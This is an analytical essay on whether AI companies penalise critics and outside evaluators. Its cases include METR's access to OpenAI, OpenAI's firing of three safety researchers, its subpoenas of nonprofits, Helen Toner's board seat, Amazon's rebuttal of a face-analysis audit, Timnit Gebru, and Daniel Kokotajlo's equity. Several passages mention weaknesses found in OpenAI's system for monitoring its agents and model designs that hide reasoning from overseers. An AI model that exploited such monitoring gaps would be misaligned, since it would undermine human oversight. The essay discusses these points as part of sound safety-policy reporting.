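METR has admitted that the need to stay on good terms with companies affects its work. In its joint assessment, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. It was also selective about which redactions it challenged, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate the next accident, and that this influenced their drafting and redactions. In both cases, METR stood by its conclusions.

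METR's statement is a rare signed admission of withholding claims about a lab. The omissions aren't quite self-censorship, since a careful researcher would leave out weak and irrelevant claims about anyone. But METR connected them to its relationships with the companies, and readers can't judge how weak the omitted claims were.

METR kept its access even though what it did publish was damaging. On September 30, its president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. It also continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. Some of this work may have begun before August, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on November 16, less than three months after the Hugging Face report.

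Mowshowitz reports that METR had asked to analyze incidents inside the company, but OpenAI's new agreement covers only an assessment of misbehavior in one large training run, with a second, broader project still under negotiation. The narrower scope could be a reaction to the August report, but the other evaluators also got narrow assignments, and OpenAI had good reason to limit outsiders' access even before METR embarrassed it.

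METR may be unusually hard to punish. It secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months before the Hugging Face report, and after the incident OpenAI needed someone credible to assess its work, so dropping METR would have looked terrible. A little-known three-person evaluator could lose its access without causing a scandal, and might not know whether its last report was the reason.

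Free credits matter more to small groups for the same reason. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 in credits during the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the money it had just raised, but about as much as the MATS fellowship would pay six researchers for a year. OpenAI also allowed the investigators to run far more queries at once than most customers can. Without this higher limit, even a well-funded evaluator might not have had time to analyze so many records.

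### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had pushed for more openness toward outsiders. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries reporting from The Wall Street Journal.

The background to the case is a disagreement about how to build AI models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to check what a model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to do this. Their co-authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

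By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing model designs in which less of the reasoning would be visible. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and Balesni shared it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal. He says that he removed company secrets from it and that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

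Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He says he warned colleagues that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused." Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging the company's meetings, which may have made its security staff more suspicious.

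Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

Korbak and Balesni report different explanations from OpenAI. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

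Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

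The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny sharing confidential information outside the company. On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

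OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what was in the letter, but declined to describe it because it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

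The Journal's reporting on the Signal chats gave some support to OpenAI's account but didn't settle the matter. An investigator looking for a leak would naturally distrust disappearing messages, since nobody can check what was in them. But Korbak called the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and many people use it for innocent reasons. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, and that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denied giving The Information any confidential material and said he never shares such material with reporters.

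Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons were weak and probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. That is suspicious, but a wide search of three people's phones and accounts could also turn up three different violations. Balesni isn't certain of the motive himself. After the Journal's report, he said part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

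The researchers probably didn't lose their jobs over their opinions alone. Pachocki publicly expressed the same worry that companies might race to build models nobody can monitor, and he remained chief scientist. OpenAI's research leaders also agreed with the letter that preserving the ability to monitor models would take a commitment from the whole industry. Korbak and Balesni differed from Pachocki in how much they had dealt with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said Signal wasn't the *only* reason, which implies that it was one of them. Talking to an outsider was part of how they got into trouble, whether the company objected to the contact itself, to the app, or to a leak it believed had happened.

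### Whether lab employees will still talk

A lab employee deciding whether to answer an outside researcher's question faces the same calculation as a critic. Suppose she earns $550,000 a year and would lose two years' pay if OpenAI fired her. If she thinks a conversation carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of that, its expected cost is $110, which she might accept to help a friend. If the dismissals lead her to think the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost rises to $1,100. These numbers are invented, but a small increase in a remote risk could easily end many casual conversations.

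Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to be honest with auditors. Korbak and Wang know the people involved, but they also have a dispute with the company. None of the frightened employees has spoken publicly, though fear would explain their silence. OpenAI points out that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organizations.

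An outside researcher who publicly criticizes a lab might no longer be able to ask someone there whether she has misunderstood a test before she publishes a criticism of it. Her mistakes would then be more likely to be published and damage her reputation. She would also find it harder to organize a paper like the one Balesni and Korbak led in 2025, which had co-authors from four competing companies.

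An employee who avoided all outsiders to protect his own job wouldn't be punishing a critic for anything she had written. But known critics would probably lose more contacts than other outsiders, because if security staff search an employee's phone after a leak, a chat with a friendly professor looks less suspicious than one with somebody who has spent the year attacking the company.

Greenblatt's experience is more encouraging. He had publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and helped write an embarrassing report about it. According to Balesni, OpenAI then suspected him in a leak. METR hired him anyway, and OpenAI still signed its November agreement with METR. The people known to have lost their jobs all worked at OpenAI.

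Formal evaluations may replace some of the lost contact, but they give outsiders less freedom. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators who joined OpenAI in November can't use its internal messaging system and can speak only to certain people. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumors as fact, but it also makes it hard for employees to get a concern into a public report without the company's involvement.

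Korbak wants labs to write clear rules for how employees can deal with auditors. Anthropic partly did this in October, when it agreed to give METR staff office space, hardware and access to internal systems much like an employee's. It said its employees should share information with METR, except in a few categories such as the design of its models. An Anthropic employee can therefore check whether she may answer a question from METR. The rule doesn't help a professor or blogger who asks her the same question. Even permission may not feel like enough to employees, since Balesni says he had OpenAI's authorization to talk to Greenblatt and lost his job anyway.

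## Subpoenas, boardroom pressure and public attacks

A researcher who never hears back about a job can only guess whether a lab held her criticism against her. If the lab's lawyers send her a subpoena, or its chief executive complains about her in an email, she knows who acted, but she may not know whether the company wanted to silence her.

### How Musk's lawsuit reached OpenAI's critics

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing its leaders of stealing a charity by adding a for-profit business to a nonprofit. He asked the court to remove Altman and unwind the company's restructuring (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025, accusing Musk of trying to take the company down with press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a sham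 takeover bid (OpenAI, 2025).

Each side could then demand evidence from people outside the case. In an American civil lawsuit, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The recipient can hand over the documents, negotiate, object in writing or ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. If she objects, the side that issued it has to persuade the judge to order her to comply. A lawyer can therefore ask for much more than a court would enforce, and the recipient still has to pay for legal advice to find out what she can refuse.

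The counterclaims gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask outsiders about Musk. If he had secretly paid a nonprofit to attack the company, the payment could be evidence of the campaign OpenAI alleged. Even Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who criticized the subpoenas, accepted that the company had a right to such evidence, provided its requests were narrow and well-founded.

In early August 2025, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that then had three full-time employees, and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his door as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife.

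On August 19 a man with legal documents knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was in California, so he and his organization each received a 15-page subpoena by email. He had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and had organized an open letter about the company's restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed.

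*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October 20. Besides Encode and The Midas Project, they included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI; the campaign group Ekō; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity; and the San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaking charity. OpenAI also served the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, personally.

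### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the requests to Calvin himself, saying that people could judge what they were really about. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed all nine. They cover the following subjects:

| What OpenAI wanted from Calvin | Number of requests | Limited to suspected competitors and their associates? |
|---|---|---|
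| Any part Musk played in founding or funding Encode | 2 | Yes |
| Contact with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | 2 | Mostly, though the institute is a nonprofit |
| Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | 1 | Yes |
| Musk's takeover bid, or any other attempt to buy OpenAI | 1 | No, although Musk led the bid |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | 1 | No |
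| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | 1 | No |
| Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | 1 | No |

SB 53 is a California law that requires some AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode worked on the bill, which the legislature was still considering when the subpoenas arrived. Calvin said OpenAI's demand covered his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

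In its subpoena to Johnston, OpenAI asked for the names of all his organization's funders and everything the organization had about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of them had spoken to him in confidence, and complying would have revealed to OpenAI which of its former employees had helped its critics.

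### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin told Field saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it, so it wouldn't hand over any documents, Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025).

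A subpoena on this scale costs much more to answer than to send. OpenAI could reuse most of its requests for each group, but every recipient had to search its own records and get its own legal advice. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that complying would be costly and that asking a judge to cancel the subpoena would cost just as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

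Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he didn't have to produce everything OpenAI wanted. But when he tried to buy legal insurance afterward, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. Futurism's account differs slightly, saying that brokers refused him because of news coverage of the subpoenas.

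The insurers declined Johnston because OpenAI's subpoena had made him look likely to need a lawyer again, whether or not the company foresaw this. The loss of coverage could outlast the lawsuit. A watchdog without insurance risks its own money whenever it accuses a company of wrongdoing, and The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

The subpoenas also took up time. Johnston pointed out that they came in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring, which OpenAI completed that October. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the press was covering the subpoenas instead of what would happen to the charity's assets.

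None of the three seems to have stopped criticizing the company. Calvin did hold back the full story for about two months because, he told Goldman, he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from SB 53 while the bill was being negotiated. Johnston thought the tactic might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced or more easily intimidated.

Groups that didn't receive a subpoena may have noticed too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders about OpenAI's foundation, along with its close ties to the business and its freedom to decide how much of its wealth to give away. The leaders' unease therefore can't be attributed to the subpoenas alone, and it doesn't show that they kept quiet.

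### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon defended the subpoenas on the day Calvin went public. He said OpenAI was protecting itself against Musk, who he said wanted to damage the company for his own financial benefit. He also said Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. He called subpoenas routine and said anyone who joined a lawsuit could expect one.

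Encode had filed an amicus brief, an argument submitted to the court by someone outside the case. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments and addressed whether blocking the restructuring would be in the public interest. Page replied that filing it didn't make Encode a party to the case, that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits over such briefs, and that the brief disclosed its funding. Both men could be right about the funding, because disclosing who paid for a brief doesn't reveal everyone who funds the organization.

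The brief also can't explain the other subpoenas. Page said that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed nothing in the case. Kwon later said that several groups, some of them "suddenly newly formed," had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised questions about who was funding them.

Johnston answered that The Midas Project was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk or spoken with him. He added that the group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison." Counting back from October 2025, the group started in March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued. But ChatGPT had already made AI companies famous by then, so someone could have decided to monitor them without Musk's prompting.

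Kwon said of the request about SB 53 that lawyers normally begin with broad language and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonize it with other rules. In a letter to California's governor, the company had proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this would have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important parts of the law.

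Kwon was more reassuring about the deputy at Calvin's door. He said the law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The visit isn't good evidence that OpenAI chose a deputy to frighten Calvin, though an unexpected visit from one would frighten most people.

### Rulings and the end of Musk's case

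By late August, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to buy it said she was reconsidering that permission after seeing how much evidence the company was seeking under it. On August 29, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the $97.4 billion bid and any role Meta had played in it, ruling that the subject would have to wait (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025).

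Those rulings concerned the takeover bid, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI could read Calvin's messages about SB 53. Encode objected and did not hand over its documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers and said in October that discovery had closed. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena on October 2, about five weeks after the magistrate judge's ruling.

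Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) reports that the jurors never reached the merits and that Musk's lawyer planned to appeal. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI had good grounds for the subpoenas.

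The trial showed that OpenAI had some reason to suspect Musk and Zuckerberg of working together, since the evidence included text messages in which they discussed trying to buy the company. But those messages are very weak evidence that either of them was paying a one-man nonprofit in Oklahoma.

### Suspicion, aggressive lawyers or intimidation

The subpoenas were a penalty for criticism in the sense that OpenAI burdened these groups because of what they had said. Kwon's explanation makes this fairly clear. He said OpenAI had singled out the groups because they opposed its restructuring and might have had Musk's backing. A nonprofit that had praised the restructuring wouldn't have received a subpoena on those grounds.

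It is much less clear that OpenAI wanted to frighten anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's attorneys, described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest. The suspicion that competitors were funding the groups was least far-fetched for the Future of Life Institute, which had accepted $10 million from Musk in 2015.

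OpenAI later did something similar to at least one company that hadn't criticized it. In April 2026 its lawyers told the talent agency WME to preserve its communications, explain its work for Musk and disclose whether it was working with Meta (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel's WME in Musk legal drama*). That month Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate Musk for anticompetitive behavior (Mediafax, *OpenAI solicită autorităților din California și Delaware să investigheze „comportamentul anticoncurențial” al lui Musk*). OpenAI's leaders probably believed Musk was organizing attacks on them.

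But they had stronger grounds for approaching WME. Its chief had played a role in Musk's bid for OpenAI, and the agency had begun sending out press releases for Musk's lawyer. For most of the nonprofits, the only public sign of a link to Musk was that they disliked the restructuring. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said most of the AI safety community disliked it too.

Suppose Musk funded 5% of the nonprofits that follow AI, and that all of those groups and 70% of the others opposed the restructuring. Learning that a group opposed the restructuring would then raise the chance that Musk funded it from 5% to 7%.

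The requests about legislation are the hardest to reconcile with an innocent motive. Negotiation might explain why OpenAI asked for "all" documents on a subject, but not why it chose that subject. It seems to have chosen the bills according to what each group had lobbied for. It asked Encode about SB 53, which Encode had worked on, and asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, including a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

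An overzealous lawyer may have been responsible. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired lawyers who always use such tactics and then failed to supervise them. Mowshowitz would have found this easier to forgive if Kwon had apologized. Kwon instead called the requests routine, which made it harder to blame the lawyers alone.

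Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career." He agreed that Musk was trying to harm OpenAI but thought there was plenty of public material to fight him with. He warned his colleagues against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one," and said that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting people with little power.

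Achiam's remark about his career is evidence only of what he feared. Four months later, in February 2026, OpenAI disbanded his team and made him its chief futurist. That could have been a promotion, a way to sideline him or an ordinary reorganization, and the timing doesn't help much in deciding which.

### The risk to an individual researcher

The known targets of OpenAI's subpoenas were mostly organizations that campaigned or lobbied, and the three people it is known to have served personally, Calvin, Johnston and Tegmark, each worked for such an organization. To subpoena a professor who published a critical paper about one of its models, OpenAI would need a lawsuit to which the paper was relevant. It would also be harder to argue that a competitor might be paying for a chatbot test than for a campaign to block a corporate restructuring.

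Page was closer to an independent critic. He had worked with several of the groups on a public letter against the restructuring, and he said in October that he hadn't received a subpoena. He attributed this partly to living in London, where an American company would have to use an international treaty to serve him.

Signing a letter carried very little risk. Suppose OpenAI had quietly subpoenaed 20 of the 10,000 people who signed Johnston's letter, and each needed 40 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour. Each would owe $20,000, almost four months' pay for a MATS fellow, but because a signer's chance of being subpoenaed would be 1 in 500, the expected cost would be only $40. For someone who helped write a report based on leaks from former employees, the chance might be closer to one in four, which would raise the expected cost to $5,000. These probabilities are guesses, and the cost estimates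 don't include stress.

A subpoena to someone else can also expose a researcher. If she had sent Johnston a candid message about the restructuring, OpenAI's demand for documents would have covered it, and he would have had to decide whether to fight for her privacy. She might reasonably become more careful about what she writes to advocates, even if she isn't worried about what she publishes.

A critic's employer makes a large difference when she is subpoenaed. A university has lawyers who regularly handle subpoenas, although they represent the university, whose interests may differ from hers. A blogger would have to find her own lawyer.

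### Helen Toner's seat on the board

Two years earlier, Sam Altman had objected to a paper co-written by Helen Toner, a member of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. In October 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published the paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say.

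The paper's central idea is the costly signal, a promise or action that people believe because someone who didn't mean it would have too much to lose by it. Delaying a profitable product is stronger evidence that a company cares about safety than saying so, because the company gives something up. The paper gave OpenAI some credit for publishing a document on GPT-4's risks, but said that the launch of ChatGPT had spurred competitors to rush. It praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to that rush.

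Altman complained to Toner, then described their conversation in an email to colleagues that The New York Times reported on that November. He thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether she should leave the board.

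Accounts differ on what Altman did next. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her out. The New Yorker had reported earlier that some directors thought he had misrepresented their colleagues' views on removing her. A person who knew Altman's view of the dispute said he accepted that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get her removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

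In March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the events, Altman said publicly that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI. He didn't name her, and he apologized for not handling the situation with more grace and care.

The evidence of Altman's motive is unusually good. He objected to the paper in writing, and he later more or less admitted that he had wanted a director off the board because he thought she was doing harm. If the accounts are right, he tried to penalize Toner for published research.

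Toner lost her seat in the settlement that followed Altman's firing, not through the earlier attempt to remove her. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, for reasons that Toner says went back well before the paper. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, he returned within days, and she resigned. She would very likely have had to leave after voting to fire him even if she had never written about Anthropic.

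Few outside researchers could face the same kind of pressure. Toner worked at a university, but she also sat on OpenAI's board. Regulators and journalists could therefore treat her criticism as coming from within the company, and Altman had a fair argument that a director should raise her concerns with the board before publishing them. But OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, so an honest comparison with a more cautious competitor was arguably part of her job.

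Altman also had leverage over Toner that he wouldn't have had over most academics. OpenAI's directors chose one another, so to remove her from the board he only had to persuade a few people he spoke to regularly. He had no comparable influence over her position at Georgetown. She stayed at her center there, became its interim executive director in 2025 and went on criticizing OpenAI. When Calvin described his subpoena, Toner praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work," Goldman reported.

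### Amazon and the face-analysis audit

A company can also attack a critic's work in public. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an undergraduate at the University of Toronto, and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, published an audit, *Actionable Auditing*. They gave commercial systems photographs of members of parliament from six countries and checked how often each system got the person's gender wrong.

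Amazon's system, Rekognition, made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 31% of the images of darker-skinned women, or roughly 85 of 271. The margin of error on the 31% is less than six percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii had all improved since doing badly in Buolamwini's earlier audit.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, wrote that the study's findings were misleading. He said that guessing a person's gender is a different task from facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity, and that the researchers hadn't tested the latest version of Amazon's software. He also said Amazon had tested similar photographs and found no false matches at the confidence level it recommended to police.

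Wood was right that matching faces and classifying them are different tasks. But that also meant Amazon's own test, which measured how well Rekognition matched faces, didn't rebut the findings of Raji and Buolamwini's audit, which measured how well it classified them.

That April, more than two dozen AI researchers published a letter defending the audit, and dozens more signed later. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. They argued that bias in one kind of face-processing system is a reason to worry about the other, especially when the police are customers, and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police departments. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, so the audit was at most part of the reason.

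Amazon was responding to the criticism, but a public rebuttal isn't necessarily a penalty. A company has to be able to dispute a study, and it would be strange to want labs to ignore research about them. A rebuttal can still hurt a researcher if readers trust the company more than they trust her, and an undergraduate has much less reputation to rely on than Amazon. Replying also takes time she would otherwise spend on her next paper.

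Neither researcher's career appears to have suffered. Raji held a fellowship at Mozilla and began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Buolamwini finished hers at MIT, continued to lead the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, and published a book about her work. Time put both on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

The letter probably helped, because anyone unsure about the technical argument could see that leading researchers sided with the students. The audit was also easy to defend because it found a large effect and its method was published. A student whose test of a chatbot was sound but harder to explain might not find two dozen people willing to sign a letter for her. If a company attacked her test and she gave up on the subject, few people would hear about her.

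## How far the punishment of employees applies to outsiders

The best-known penalties for criticizing AI companies fell on people who worked for them. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute about a research paper, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in 2024 to keep his right to criticize OpenAI. To punish an outside critic, such as a professor or blogger, a company would have to want to and have a way to do it. These cases are mostly evidence about what companies want, though outsiders who read about them may well conclude that they could be next.

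### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Bender's doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major and some other Google employees. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, picked up prejudices from more web text than anyone could check, and wrote so fluently that readers might think the models understood what they were writing. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without understanding what they mean. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

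That November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google couldn't meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also told an internal group for women that the company's diversity work was achieving nothing. In early December, while she was on vacation, Google ended her employment.

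Gebru said Google had fired her over the paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation, according to iDNES.cz's *Kritizovala nucený odchod kolegyně, tak Google propustil taky manažerku*. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had reached its reviewers too late and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The dispute started with the paper, so Gebru would almost certainly not have left that week without it. But Google may have been reacting to her ultimatum and her message to colleagues as much as to what she had written about language models.

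Mitchell publicly criticized how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked her out of its network. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) reported that, according to Google, an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with people outside the company. Google fired her the following month for moving confidential documents and employees' private information out of the company.

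"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 with four listed authors, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell." By then Google had parted with Gebru and Mitchell. Bender, whom Google didn't employ, kept her professorship and became one of the best-known critics of chatbots. Google had also been willing to let the paper appear without its employees' names, which suggests that it objected more to its own staff making these criticisms than to their being published.

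Bender had a secure university job, so her experience doesn't show that every outsider was safe. If Google decided not to hire McMillan-Major because of the paper, for example, she might never know.

Google could still influence outsiders who wrote with its employees. That December, according to iDNES.cz, Reuters reported that the company had introduced a review of papers on "sensitive topics," such as the oil industry and recommendation systems, to avoid legal and regulatory trouble. A professor with a coauthor at Google would have to wait for that review, though she could avoid it by writing alone.

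Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after she left, with about $3.7 million from foundations, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. Both kept criticizing large AI companies. Gebru was already well known, partly because she had co-written Buolamwini's first audit of face-analysis systems. A junior researcher who lost her job the same way would probably have struggled to raise that much.

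### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Labs pay their employees partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Someone who quits normally loses the unvested part and keeps the rest. OpenAI's paperwork let the company cancel even vested equity if a departing employee refused to sign a release. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred the signer from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed.

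Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, quit OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quoted him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, and he estimated it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

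After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

If OpenAI kept its word after this reversal, Kokotajlo lost none of his vested equity. People still sometimes say he gave it up, as Transformer reported him saying before the reversal. He lost his salary and any unvested equity, as he would have on leaving almost any company with similar pay. For several weeks, though, he had good reason to think he had given up most of what his family owned.

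OpenAI's agreements could do harm even if, as Altman said, the company never took anyone's vested equity. Suppose 50 people leave a company with such a policy, 49 sign and keep quiet, and one refuses. If the company lets that person keep their equity, it can truthfully say it has never taken anyone's, but it has still silenced 49 people. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many former employees signed or how many of them had criticisms.

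That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Three outside researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter under their own names. They were also among the most famous people in the field, so it's hard to say how much of their willingness to be named came from not working at OpenAI.

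### Which of these tools work on outsiders

Most of the pressure on Gebru and Kokotajlo depended on a contract with the company.

| Tool | What the lab needs | Can it reach someone who never worked there? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | An employment contract | No, though a lab could complain to her employer |
| Canceling equity | Equity that the lab can revoke | Only if it paid her in equity, for example as an adviser |
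| Non-disparagement agreement | Her signature | Only if she signed one |
| Confidentiality agreement | Her signature and, usually, information it gave her | Yes, if she tests unreleased models or consults for the lab |

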